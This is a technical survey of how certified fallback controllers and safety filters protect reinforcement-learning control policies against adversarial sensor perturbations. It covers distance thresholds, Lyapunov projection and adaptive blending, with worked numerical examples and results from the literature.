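# Guarding learned control policies against adversarial observations with a certified robust fallback

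## Learned controllers, false observations and certified fallbacks

A learned control policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings into commands for a physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or a power grid. Engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out actions, mostly in simulation, and is adjusted towards those that earn more reward. Such policies can perform very well, but they lack a proof of safety, and small deliberate changes to their inputs can lead them to issue harmful commands. One family of defences adds a fallback and a guard to the network. The fallback is a simpler, more cautious controller with a safety proof. The guard, also called a safety filter, shield, monitor or decision module, checks each action the network proposes and hands control to the fallback if the action fails the check. However, the guard and the fallback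 also need sensor readings, and an attacker who can falsify the network's readings may be able to falsify theirs.

### The feedback loop

A controller works in a loop. Sensors report on the system's state, meaning its true physical condition, and their report is the observation. The controller turns the observation into an action, the action moves the system to a new state, and the loop repeats. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026), a paper on guards for systems that estimate their state with a neural network, uses a taxiing aircraft as an example. The aircraft's state is its position along the runway, its sideways distance from the centreline and its heading. The observation is a small camera image, the action is a rudder angle, and the loop runs ten times a second. The aircraft is safe as long as it stays within 10 metres of the centreline.

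The next state is f(x, u, d), where x is the current state, u is the action and d is a disturbance that covers outside forces, worn actuators and errors in the model. The observation y depends on x and on ordinary sensor noise. An attacker replaces y with a perturbed observation ỹ, in which no single number, such as the brightness of one pixel, differs from its value in y by more than ε. Without some perturbation bound, the attacker could report anything, and the observation would carry no information. A guarantee proved for changes up to ε does not extend to larger ones.

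Feedback lets a controller correct for disturbances. If a gust moves the aircraft a metre to the right, the next image shows the shift and the controller steers back. This only works while the images show the aircraft's position accurately.

### False observations and physical pushes

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formal description of the threat. It starts from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. The state-adversarial version adds an adversary ν, which replaces s in the policy's input with some ν(s) from a permitted set B(s), usually the near neighbours of s. The policy π then draws its action from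 π(a | ν(s)), but the next state still depends on the true s. The paper gives the example of a car that plans its route by GPS. False coordinates don't change the car's position, but the car may hit a wall if it follows a route planned from them.

The attacker may do this at every step. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) also describe more covert attacks only at a few chosen moments, so a useful guarantee has to hold for any pattern of interference. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* that small errors can compound over long runs.

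Zhang and colleagues show how to calculate the most reward that such an adversary can take from a fixed policy. Finding the best policy against it is harder. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy at least as good as any randomised one, but with false observations a randomised policy can beat every deterministic one, and sometimes no policy is best from all starting states. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the loss of reward is at most a constant α times the largest shift in action probabilities that a permitted perturbation can cause. The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest one-step reward, where the discount factor γ is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps for each step of delay. At the common setting of γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest one-step reward, whereas the values of two policies can differ by at most 200 times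 that reward. The limit is therefore informative only when the shift in probabilities is around 1 per cent or less. It also covers only reward, and a policy can collect plenty of reward while breaking safety rules.

A physical push differs from a false observation because it changes x itself, through d or through the dynamics. The controller reads the result correctly and can respond to it, whereas under a false observation it responds to a situation that does not exist. The two are easy to confuse because resistance to either is called robustness. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns that some papers use "robust reinforcement learning" to mean robustness to worst-case dynamics, not to perturbed observations. Some published defences have been tested only against pushes. Zhang and colleagues make this complaint about an earlier method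 by Pattanaik and co-workers, whose evaluation concentrated on changes to the environment. Even good results in such tests are weak evidence about false observations.

### What attacks have done to learned controllers

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, attacked policies trained with safe reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to earn reward while keeping a separate tally of violations, the safety cost, below a limit. In their Car-Run task, a simulated car earns reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurs cost when it crosses a boundary or breaks a speed limit. Without an attack, the ordinary policy averaged a cost of 0.16 and a reward of 561 per episode. When its observations were perturbed by at most 0.05, its cost rose to about 184 and its reward rose to 625, so anyone monitoring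 only the reward would have seen an improvement.

Part of the explanation applies to any task where violating the constraints increases reward. Liu and colleagues prove that in such tasks, the best policy that satisfies the constraints uses its whole cost allowance on average, which leaves no margin for false observations.

These results are old and come from simple simulated robots. Policies that Liu and colleagues trained against the attacks did much better. On Car-Run, their cost under attack was practically zero, and they earned about a tenth less reward. On Car-Circle, where the car drives in a circle inside a restricted area, cost under attack fell to between 1 and 9, but the policies earned about two fifths less reward. None of these results is a certificate, and later work gives reason to doubt how far the protection extends.

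Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked controllers about which they had only recordings of safe behaviour, 20 episodes per controller in the simulated tasks. At the largest perturbations they report, average safety cost still rose from 0.10 to 256.62 on CarRun and from 0.01 to 11.93 in the driving simulator MetaDrive, where the reward barely changed. However, the attack did no better than random noise in 3 of 15 combinations of task and perturbation bound.

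They also tried it on the hardened policies that Liu and colleagues had released. On CarCircle, the two versions trained against attacks had costs of 65 and 67, compared with 97 for the ordinary policy. On a drone task, those two versions did worse than the ordinary policy, with costs of 108 and 210 compared with 66. The perturbation bound was nominally two to four times the one used in the original training, so the results do not cleanly refute that training, although an attacker has no reason to stay within the conditions the policy was trained under.

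The same study also tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 segments under attack, but in none of the 20 segments without an attack or the 5 with random noise of the same size. Fan and colleagues added the perturbations in the robot's software, downstream of the camera, and did not try to fool the camera from outside. The experiment therefore assumes an attacker who has already broken into the perception system.

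### Certified fallbacks and their price

A certified fallback is a controller with a certificate, which is a proof that it keeps a stated property, such as staying on the runway, whenever stated assumptions hold. The proof must cover future states as well as the current one. The safe set contains every state that meets the requirement now, including that of an aircraft 9.9 metres from the centreline and pointing outwards, even though no rudder command will keep it on the runway. The guarantee therefore applies only in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback provably keeps the system safe for ever. This region is an invariant set, meaning that the system never leaves it while the fallback is in control and disturbances stay within the assumed limits.

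*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains how to prove, without examining every possible trajectory, that a system can stay safe. The proof requires a smooth function h of the state such that all states with h(x) ≥ 0 lie inside the safe set. It is then enough to check the edge of that region, where h(x) = 0. If at every point on the edge some available action keeps h from falling, the system can stay inside the region indefinitely.

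In principle, almost any fallback will work. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) presents a theorem that holds for an arbitrary fallback, provided that the guard can accurately predict whether the fallback will succeed. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives an extreme example, in which a drone at zero altitude and zero speed stays there if its controller does nothing. This is about as strong as a safety guarantee can be, but a drone that stays on the ground is useless, which is why nobody runs the fallback all the time.

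A guard lets the learned policy act and uses the fallback only when needed, but it still loses some performance. Conservatism is the performance lost because the guard refuses actions that would have been safe. A weak fallback has a small recoverable region, so the guard must intervene earlier and more often. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of conservatism by counting the gates a simulated race car passed. Several guards had a safety rate of 100 per cent, but their averages ranged from 94 to 159 gates. Performance also depends on how a guard is tuned. One design reached a safety rate of 98 per cent with 125.5 gates. A more cautious setting raised the safety rate to 100 per cent but reduced the gates to 120.8. Keeping the original setting and slightly shrinking the certified region gave 100 per cent and 124.9 gates, so most of the progress lost to the more cautious setting was avoidable.

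Caution also gives a learned policy some protection. Fan and colleagues found that CarRun policies from a different training method drove more slowly, earned 7 to 15 per cent less reward, and had zero cost under attack for ε up to 0.10. At ε = 0.20 the violations returned, with costs of 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster policy.

### What a guard can compare

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, describes a guarded system as having a fallback, a monitor that judges the proposed action, and an intervention scheme that replaces the action if necessary. These systems differ mostly in what the monitor compares.

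In the simplest comparison, the guard computes the fallback's action and accepts the learned action if the two are close enough. This takes little computation, but the distance between two commands is only a rough measure of danger. A small difference in rudder angle near the edge of the runway may be more dangerous than a large one in the middle.

A guard can instead predict the state that the proposed action would lead to and test whether recovery would still be possible from there. The established Simplex architecture, which pairs an unverified controller with a simple verified one, uses this kind of test to decide when to switch between them. Rober and colleagues write V(x) for the smallest safety margin that the system will meet from state x onwards if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as the model allows. In the version for a known state, the guard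 allows the proposed action u if the next state, f(x, u, d), satisfies V(f(x, u, d)) ≥ 0 for every allowed disturbance d. Otherwise it replaces u with the action that has the best worst-case outcome.

That test assumes x is known. When the observation may be false, the guard can compute every state consistent with ỹ and ε, and accept u only if its worst outcome across those states is still recoverable.

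Suppose the aircraft is 9 metres to the right of the centreline and an attack shifts the estimate to 6 metres. The learned policy steers back too gently. If the fallback reads the same estimate, it may well do the same, and a guard that compares their actions would then find that they agree. A guard that checks consequences starts its prediction from 6 metres and can approve an action that is unsafe from 9. Even if it intervenes, the fallback's correction would be for the wrong position. The worst-case comparison can detect the problem, but only if 9 metres is among the states it includes.

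The certificates in this example are valid, but h and V are functions of the true state and the proofs hold only for that state, while the guard has only an estimate of it. Rober and colleagues observe that most work on such guards assumes perfect knowledge of the state. Even ordinary noise violates that assumption. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) explains that by the time a guard engages, the true state may already lie outside the region from which recovery is possible, and that a margin that covers the error at one moment may not cover it later. The paper's remedy relies on a statistical model of the estimation error, and errors caused by an attacker need not follow that model.

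The learned policy, the guard and the fallback do not have to share their inputs, however. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) extends the ordinary guard to spoofed sensors, but assumes that some sensors remain free of attack. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, which addresses unreliable estimates rather than attackers, hands control to a fallback that uses only the measurements still considered reliable. The drone on the ground needs no measurement at all. So however strict a guard's comparison is, one has to check separately whether each component reads the false observation or something the attacker could not reach.

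## Limiting how far the learned action may differ from the fallback's

The simplest guard carries out the learned action u_L if ‖u_L − u_F‖ ≤ τ, where u_F is the fallback's action and τ is a fixed threshold. Otherwise it carries out u_F. The distance between the two actions is only a rough measure of danger, but for some systems one can calculate a firm limit on how far the state can stray under this rule.

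### The SafeDAgger rule

An early form of the rule comes from imitation learning, in which a novice network learns to copy an expert controller. A novice trained only on recordings of the expert soon makes small errors that take it to states the recordings don't cover, where its behaviour is unpredictable. The DAgger algorithm lets the novice drive while the expert supplies the correct action for each state the novice reaches. This produces better training data, but the novice may crash while collecting it. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, therefore proposed SafeDAgger, in which the novice drives only where its action is likely to be close to the expert's.

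SafeDAgger's tests used a racing simulator with steering commands between −1 and 1. The threshold on the squared difference was 0.0025, so the novice's and expert's commands could differ by at most 0.05. About 78 per cent of the initial training examples met this limit. Since the expert may be a human whose time is expensive, SafeDAgger uses a small additional network to predict whether the difference would exceed the threshold, instead of requiring the expert's action at every step. With this guard, a novice that had received only the initial training drove the test tracks perfectly. The expert was in control for 7 per cent of the time on empty roads and 11 per cent in traffic.

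Zhang and Cho were not concerned with attackers, but their set-up shows why each component's input matters. The novice received a camera image, while the expert was a program with access to the simulator's true state. The guard took its input from inside the novice's network, so it depended on the same image. A false image could therefore lead the guard to leave the novice in control, even though the expert had the correct state. The comparison between the novice's and expert's actions also ignored braking, so a novice that steered correctly but failed to brake could have passed.

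*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) uses the name SafeDAgger* for the version that computes the actual difference at every step. Any firm guarantee needs this version, because a network that predicts the difference may be wrong. Another variant, LazyDAgger, has a high and a low threshold. According to *TubeDAgger* (2025), this prevents the rapid switching that occurs when there is only one threshold and the difference hovers around it. A guarantee must be based on the high threshold.

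### The bound, and what a false reading adds to it

In a linear system with next state x′ = Ax + Bu, the fallback can be u_F = −Kx, where the gain matrix K sets how strongly the fallback reacts to the observed state. The fallback is stabilising if repeated multiplication by A − BK shrinks every state towards zero.

Whatever the learned policy proposes, the action that reaches the system is u_F + e, where e is no larger than τ. If the guard refuses the proposal, e is simply zero. Substituting this into the equation gives

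x′ = (A − BK)x + Be.

The learned policy now appears only as a disturbance of limited size. After t steps from a starting state x₀, the size of the state is at most

‖(A − BK)ᵗ‖ ‖x₀‖ + τ (‖B‖ + ‖(A − BK)B‖ + ‖(A − BK)²B‖ + …).

The starting state's contribution dies away, and the sum in brackets is finite because the fallback is stabilising. An engineer can therefore compute the bound before the system runs. The bound is proportional to τ and doesn't depend on how the network works or how badly an attacker has distorted its input. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same argument for a learned controller that stays within a limited error of an optimal stabilising one. It treats the error as a bounded disturbance and shows that the state ends up near the target. The proof assumes that both controllers read the true state.

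Now suppose that the fallback reads x + v instead of x, where the error v is no larger than the perturbation bound ε. Its action becomes −Kx − Kv, and the system follows

x′ = (A − BK)x + B(e − Kv).

The total disturbance can now reach τ + ‖K‖ε. The guard limits e but not Kv, because it measures the learned action's distance from a fallback action that already includes that error.

A one-dimensional example shows the sizes involved. Let the next state be 1.2x + u, so that without control any deviation from zero grows by a fifth at each step. The fallback applies −0.7 times the reading, which with accurate readings halves the deviation each time. Let τ be 0.1 and the reading error at most 0.05. The fallback's own error is then at most 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, and the long-run bound on the state is

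(0.1 + 0.035) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.27.

An attacker can hold the system at a true state of 0.27. A false reading of 0.22 makes the fallback propose −0.154. If the learned policy proposes −0.054, the difference is exactly 0.1 and the guard accepts the learned action. The next state is then 1.2 × 0.27 − 0.054 = 0.27.

With τ = 0, the learned policy has no influence, but the bound is still 0.035/0.5 = 0.07. This 0.07 comes from the fallback alone, so comparing actions cannot remove it. If the attacker can falsify only the network's input and the fallback has its own accurate sensor, the bound is 0.2 however large the perturbation is.

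A better fallback helps only a little. A gain of 1.2 reduces the remainder from 0.07 to 0.06, the lowest any fixed gain achieves in this example. A higher gain amplifies the reading error, and a lower one corrects too slowly (a gain of 0.3 leaves 0.15).

The same calculation can give the largest threshold that meets a safety requirement. If the state must stay within 0.25, τ can be at most 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.035 = 0.09. Larger reading errors lower this limit, which reaches zero at an ε of about 0.18. The guard would then have to carry out the fallback's action at every step.

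This analysis assumes a linear system and an actuator that can apply any action the fallback outputs. If the action in the example were limited to a magnitude of 1, no controller could bring the state back from beyond 5, because the deviation would grow by more than the actuator could remove. The bound is useful only if it keeps the system well inside the region where the fallback works.

### Proving the difference before the system runs

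A run-time comparison is unnecessary if one can prove in advance that the network will never stray too far from a stabilising controller. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) prove this kind of result against an attacker who may interfere at every step indefinitely. For unstable systems, they split the policy into K₀y + π₀(y), where y is the reading, K₀ is a stabilising linear controller and π₀ is the rest of the network's output. K₀ serves as the fallback here, although it need not be a separate device. It can be obtained, for example, by taking the slope of the network's output at zero.

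Existing verification tools, most of them built for image classifiers, can compute an upper limit on the size of π₀(y) for all readings in a given range. This seems circular, because the limit holds only while the readings stay in the range, and they stay in the range only if the residual stays small. Wang, Weng and Daniel resolve this by induction. If every reading so far has been in the range, every residual has been within its limit, and the largest reading that the linear loop could produce next can be computed from the worst-case residuals and perturbations. If that reading is still in the range, the argument repeats for the following step, and so on indefinitely.

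In the one-dimensional example, it would be enough to prove that the residual never exceeds 0.1 for readings up to 0.32. Starting from zero, the state would stay within 0.27, so a reading at most 0.05 off would stay within 0.32.

The proof does not require knowing the true state. The perturbation enters the equations through both K₀ and the network, in a term that corresponds to the 0.035 above, and the resulting bound applies to the true state. The guarantee also has no time limit, because the range is an invariant set. Many later verifiers lack this property. *Vancomycert* (2026) explains that tools that track the set of reachable states step by step are limited to finite periods because their approximation errors accumulate.

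The main test was cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole, with an attacker altering the measured angle of the pole. The baseline, a traditional method that summarises the whole residual by one worst-case ratio of output to input, could certify perturbations of at most 0.014 degrees. Wang, Weng and Daniel certified perturbations up to 5.3 times as large, about 0.074 degrees, when the pole was allowed to lean by 0.7 degrees. The comparison favoured the baseline, because they estimated its worst-case ratio from samples, and sampling can only underestimate that ratio. Still, these angles are very small, and the comparison used a linearised model with no modelling error.

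In a million steps of random perturbations of about 0.07 degrees, the pole never leaned more than about 0.07 degrees, but a deliberate sequence of perturbations of the same size made it lean about 0.44 degrees. Testing with random noise alone would therefore have underestimated the worst case by a factor of about six.

The method also worked on a model learned from data. With 100 short simulated episodes, the certified limits came close to those for the true linearised model. However, the allowance for modelling error was estimated by resampling the data, so a guarantee for the real system is only as reliable as that estimate.

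*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) applies the same idea to model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead at every step and carries out the first action of the plan. The engineer designs the controller to tolerate action errors up to a set size, then proves that the errors of a network imitating it stay within that limit. The original controller's safety and stability guarantees carry over to the network as long as the limit holds along the path the system takes.

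### Why one threshold does not suit every state

The tolerable difference between the learned action and the fallback's shrinks close to danger, as with the aircraft's rudder near the edge of the runway. Menda and colleagues therefore object that a single threshold is either too strict far from danger or too lax close to it. They made the same objection a year earlier in *DropoutDAgger* (2017).

In the one-dimensional example, suppose again that the state must stay within 0.25 of zero and that the fallback's reading may be off by 0.05. At a true state of zero, the learned action can safely differ from the fallback's by 0.215 in either direction. At 0.25, it can safely differ by 0.34 inwards but only 0.09 outwards. A single threshold can therefore be at most 0.09 if it is to be safe everywhere, so the guard will refuse many harmless actions. An engineer who chose the threshold by trial and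 error might also set it too high to be safe near the edge.

Menda and colleagues wanted a rule that works without a model of the system, so they couldn't calculate the right tolerance for each state and used the state's familiarity instead. Their novice is an ensemble of networks trained on the same task, which tend to agree in states that resemble the training data and disagree elsewhere. The novice may act only if its average action is within τ of the expert's and the variance among the networks is below a second threshold, χ. They reasoned that experts usually keep away from danger, so an unfamiliar state is more likely to be dangerous.

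In a test with a simulated pendulum, each condition was set to let the novice act in the same share of the possible states. The variance condition permitted states near those in the training data. The distance condition permitted scattered states in which the two controllers happened to agree, and many of these were dangerous. Under the linear bound, chance agreement would do no harm, because any action close to the fallback's is acceptable. But the pendulum's motor had limited torque, so even the expert could recover from only some of the states. Near the edge of that region, a small departure from the expert's action may make recovery impossible.

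On a simulated running robot, the variance condition trained a better novice for the same loss in the joint performance of novice and expert. Using both conditions together always improved the joint performance. Performance was measured as distance covered, which partly reflects whether the robot fell but does not measure safety directly. Menda and colleagues also acknowledge that familiarity is a poor guide where an expert must often pass close to danger to reach its goal. *CubeDAgger* (2025) uses the two-part test as a baseline, and *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) adopts it to decide when a novice may act.

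Ensemble disagreement is an incomplete defence against false observations. In EnsembleDAgger, the novice and the expert receive the same observation, and the ensemble's variance measures how unfamiliar that observation is. If an attack makes a car beside a wall appear to be in the middle of an empty room, the observation may look familiar and the networks may well agree.

The 2017 experiments are more encouraging, but they gave the expert better information than the network. *DropoutDAgger* uses a single network, runs it repeatedly with random parts switched off, and lets it act if enough of the outputs are close to the expert's action. In one test, a simulated car had to leave a room. The network received very noisy distance measurements, while the expert received the car's exact position, and the guarded system kept a perfect safety record. However, the noise was random rather than adversarial.

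Even a correctly calculated tolerance has a related weakness if it varies with the state. In the example, the exact outward tolerance for a positive state x is 0.215 − 0.5x. Suppose the true state is 0.25 and the reading is 0.20. A guard that uses the reading will allow a difference of 0.115 instead of the correct 0.09. The fallback proposes −0.14, the learned policy may choose −0.025, and the next state is then 0.275, which breaks the requirement. The fixed threshold of 0.09 would have kept the state within 0.25, because it doesn't depend on the reading. To allow for the reading error, the variable tolerance would have to be 0.025 smaller everywhere.

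The tolerance need not shrink towards the edge if the aim is different. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) limits how much a learned policy may add to a robot arm's ordinary controller, and this limit grows as the arm gets further from its target. Far from the target, the ordinary controller is strong enough to make progress despite a large mistake, but near it a small mistake can push the arm away again. The rule is sensible for settling on a target, but it does not account for walls the arm must avoid.

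### Projecting onto stabilising actions

A guard that has a model of the system can use the condition that makes the fallback stable instead of a limit on distance from the fallback. *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) starts from a linear controller designed to withstand the worst physical disturbance within known limits. The controller's certificate is a Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The controller is stable because V falls at a rate of at least αV, for some positive α, under every permitted disturbance.

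The actions that meet this condition in state x form a set C(x), which is never empty because it always contains the linear controller's action. If the network's proposed action is in C(x), the system carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, the guard projects it onto C(x), replacing it with the nearest action in the set. When the limit on the disturbance doesn't depend on the action, the condition reduces to a single linear inequality, ηᵀu ≤ ζ, where η and ζ depend on x. To correct an action that violates this inequality, the guard only has to subtract the multiple of η that lowers ηᵀu to ζ.

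Unlike a distance threshold, this accounts for direction. An action may differ greatly from the fallback's as long as it reduces V fast enough. Donti and colleagues also apply the projection during training, so the network learns to perform well with the corrections included.

They tested the method on five simulated systems. The table gives the average loss (lower is better), first under ordinary conditions and then under a physical disturbance chosen to do as much harm as possible. Both networks were trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

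| System | Robust linear controller | Network without projection | Network with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, disturbance limit independent of action | 253 / 1009 | 21 / unstable | 33 / 2321 |
| Synthetic, disturbance limit dependent on action | 199 / 1900 | 82 / unstable | 80 / 1669 |
| Cart-pole | 10.2 / 42.2 | 7.2 / 172.1 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Quadrotor drone | 13.8 / 64.8 | 7.7 / 137.6 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
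| Small power grid | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / unstable | 0.61 / 8.91 |

Under ordinary conditions the projected network beat the robust linear controller on every system, and it never became unstable. Under attack, its losses were less than half the linear controller's on the drone but nine times the linear controller's on the power grid. The certificate guarantees stability but does not limit these losses.

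Donti and colleagues assume that the network and the projection both receive the true state, and their adversary disturbs the system but doesn't alter its sensor readings. The results therefore don't show how the method performs when observations are false.

A simplified version of the one-dimensional example suggests that it could cope worse than the distance rule. Suppose the guard accepts any action that would shrink the state by at least a fifth. The fallback passes easily because it halves the state. With accurate readings, every accepted action brings the system closer to zero, a better guarantee than the distance rule's bound of 0.2.

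Now let the true state be 0.5 and the reading 0.55. The guard will accept an action of −1.1, because from 0.55 it would lead to −0.44, which is a fifth smaller in magnitude. From the true state it leads to −0.5. A false reading of −0.55 at the next step can then send the system back to 0.5, and the swings can continue forever. With the same reading error of 0.05, the bound was 0.27 under the distance rule and 0.07 for the fallback alone. The stability condition does worse because it lets the learned policy react much more strongly to a false reading than the fallback, which would have applied only −0.385.

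Later work has extended projection from single actions to whole certificates. *LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) adds a layer to a neural network that forces its output to satisfy the matrix inequalities used in such stability proofs. In one experiment, the network produces a controller and its certificate together for a family of linear systems subject to disturbances.

*React to Surprises* (2025) addresses the assumption of a known state more directly. Its neural policies are stable by design even when the sensors measure only part of the state, so engineers can train them with any reward or data without losing stability. However, handling missing measurements is a different problem from handling measurements that an attacker has falsified.

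## Blending the two actions by an adjustable weight

A guard doesn't have to choose between the learned action u_L and the fallback's action u_F. It can also carry out a mixture of the two,

u = λu_L + (1 − λ)u_F,

where the weight λ runs from 0 (the fallback alone) to 1 (the learned policy alone). Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, apply this rule to a black-box policy, which supplies an action for any state but which the engineer can neither inspect nor retrain. Their fallback is a linear controller designed from a rough model of the system.

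The blended action is u_F + λ(u_L − u_F), so it differs from the fallback action u_F by a fraction λ of the gap between the two actions. That gap may be arbitrarily large, so a fixed λ doesn't cap the difference as a fixed distance threshold does. The earlier bound on the state therefore doesn't apply, and any guarantee has to come from how the guard chooses λ.

### Consistency, robustness and the competitive ratio

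The approach began with a simpler problem in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021). The paper considers a linear system x′ = Ax + Bu + w, where w is an outside disturbance and the controller receives forecasts of w that may be wrong. The cost of a run is the sum of the squared sizes of its states and actions. The competitive ratio is this cost divided by the lowest cost achievable with advance knowledge of every disturbance, in the worst case over all disturbances and forecasts with a given error. A controller is consistent if the ratio is close to 1 when the forecasts are perfect, and robust if the ratio stays below some limit however bad the forecasts are.

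Both properties concern total cost, so the system could still briefly enter an unsafe state if the cost of the rest of the run is low enough.

The fallback in this problem, −Kx, ignores the forecasts. A controller that trusts them fully adds a correction to prepare for the disturbances they predict, and λ-confident control adds λ times that correction. Its competitive ratio is at most

1 + 2h[λ²E/OPT + (1 − λ)²/C],

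where E measures the forecast error, OPT is the best possible cost, and h and C are constants of the system. With full trust, this equals 1 for perfect forecasts but grows without limit as they get worse. With no trust, it is 1 + 2h/C whatever the forecasts. The best weight for a known E would give 1 + 2hE/(OPT + CE), which is always below the no-trust figure.

Since E isn't known in advance, at each step the self-tuning version computes the weight that would have worked best so far. In one dimension, looking only one step ahead, this weight is the sum of wŵ divided by the sum of ŵ², where w is the disturbance and ŵ is its forecast. If every disturbance is half its forecast, the weight is 0.5. The bound for this version has an extra term that grows with how much the disturbances and forecasts vary over time, because the weight computed from earlier steps may not suit later ones.

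Li and colleagues also describe a cruder rule that follows the forecasts until their accumulated error passes a threshold, then ignores them permanently. In theory, it is perfectly consistent and almost as robust as the best controller without forecasts. But the proof uses an arbitrarily small threshold, so the rule would discard good but imperfect forecasts almost immediately.

### How a fixed weight can destabilise the system

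In the forecasting problem, a fixed weight cannot cause instability, because the feedback −Kx is the same for every λ and the weight only scales the added correction. A black-box policy has its own feedback. In their 2022 paper, Li and colleagues prove that a fixed-weight mixture can then be unstable even if each controller stabilises the system alone.

Suppose, for example, that the state consists of two numbers, p and q, and that the actuators can change each one separately.

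| Action carried out | Next p | Next q |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback's | 0.5p + 2q | 0.5q |
| Learned policy's | 0.5p | 2p + 0.5q |
| Equal mixture | 0.5p + q | p + 0.5q |

Under the fallback, q halves at every step, and p fades once q has faded. The learned policy does the same with p and q exchanged. Under the mixture, a state of p = q = 1 becomes 1.5 and 1.5, then 2.25 and 2.25, and both numbers keep growing by half at each step. They grow because the mixture lets each number increase the other, whereas under either controller alone only one number affects the other.

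The general proof is similar. Given a linear fallback and any weight strictly between 0 and 1, it constructs another linear controller in which influence between state variables runs only one way, so the controller is stable however strong that influence is. It then increases the influence until the mixture diverges. The construction requires at least two dimensions. The theorem is stated slightly too broadly. It covers every fallback except one that brings all states to zero in a single step, but it is false for a stabilising fallback that multiplies the whole state by the same factor at each step, such as one that halves both p and q. Mixing that fallback with any stabilising linear controller is safe, and the proof omits this case.

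The result means that the mixture needs its own proof, even after an engineer has separately tested the learned policy and certified the fallback.

### Lowering the weight over time

The adaptive version starts at λ = 1. At each step the guard reads the state and obtains a proposed weight λ′. It sets λ to the smaller of λ′ and the previous weight minus a fixed amount α, or to zero if that value is negative. The weight never rises, and it stops falling before reaching zero only if the state reaches its target of exactly zero. With α = 0.01, the fallback has sole control after at most 100 steps unless the state reaches that target first.

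The proposal λ′ can come from any source. Li and colleagues adapt the self-tuning rule. They compare each new state with the linear model's prediction and treat the difference as a force that the model leaves out. They check whether the learned policy's past departures from the fallback would have countered these forces. λ′ is close to 1 if they would have, near zero if the departures were unrelated to the forces, and negative if they were harmful.

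The true system in their theorem follows x′ = Ax + Bu + f(x, u), where f is everything the linear model misses. Three quantities describe it:

- ρ and C_F describe how fast the fallback works on the linear model. After t steps, a state is at most C_F ρᵗ times its original size, with ρ below 1.
- L limits how sharply f can change when the state or the action changes.
- δ is the learned policy's error. Its action differs from the best possible one by at most δ times the size of the state.

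The system is stable if L < (1 − ρ)/[C_F(1 + ‖K‖)]. The size of the state after t steps is then at most a constant times

(μ/γ)^t₀ γᵗ ‖x₀‖,

where t₀ is the step at which the weight or the state reaches zero, γ = ρ + C_F L(1 + ‖K‖) is below 1, and μ increases with δ. This theorem sets no upper limit on the learned policy's error. However bad the policy is, the fallback eventually takes over and the state shrinks. The error only affects how far the state may stray first.

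That distance can be large. Take the one-dimensional system from before, x′ = 1.2x + u with the fallback −0.7x, and suppose the learned policy applies 0.8x, which on its own would double the deviation at every step. If λ falls by only 0.05 each time, the deviation grows to about 245 times its starting size before it begins to shrink. To stay within 0.25, the system would have to start within about 0.001 of zero. Li and colleagues' proposed update would do much better here. The linear model predicts every step exactly, so there is no unmodeled force for the learned policy to counter, λ′ is zero, and the fallback takes over almost at once. The theorem does not guarantee this faster switch, however, because it holds for any choice of λ′.

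The guarantee on cost does assume a limit on the learned policy's error. It requires δ to be small enough that μ is below 1, and also below a threshold that depends on the weights in the cost. The competitive ratio is then bounded, but even for a perfect learned policy the bound is an unspecified constant rather than 1, which is weaker than the 2021 result for accurate forecasts.

### Tests on a pole and on charging stations

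Li and colleagues tested the method on cart-pole with four pretrained networks. They designed the fallback for a cart and pole with twice the true masses. When the pole started further from upright, two of the networks became unstable, but the blended controller still stabilised the pole. They replaced the fixed decrease α with a cap of 0.2 to keep the weight from falling too fast, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover this test.

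The other test used records from a public garage for electric vehicles. The learned policy trained on data from May to August 2019, before the pandemic changed when people charged their cars. The table shows average total reward, where higher is better.

| Test period | Learned policy alone | Blended controller |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 2019 | 1,602 | 1,489 |
| February to May 2020 | 766 | 840 |
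| May to August 2021 | 1,540 | 1,951 |

The blend earned 7 per cent less while conditions resembled the training data, 10 per cent more in early 2020 and 27 per cent more in 2021. The initial loss is reasonable in exchange for protection against outdated training. Li and colleagues give no figures for the fallback alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from blending. The system also violated one of the theorem's assumptions, because new cars arrive even when nothing is charging. Neither test included falsified sensor readings.

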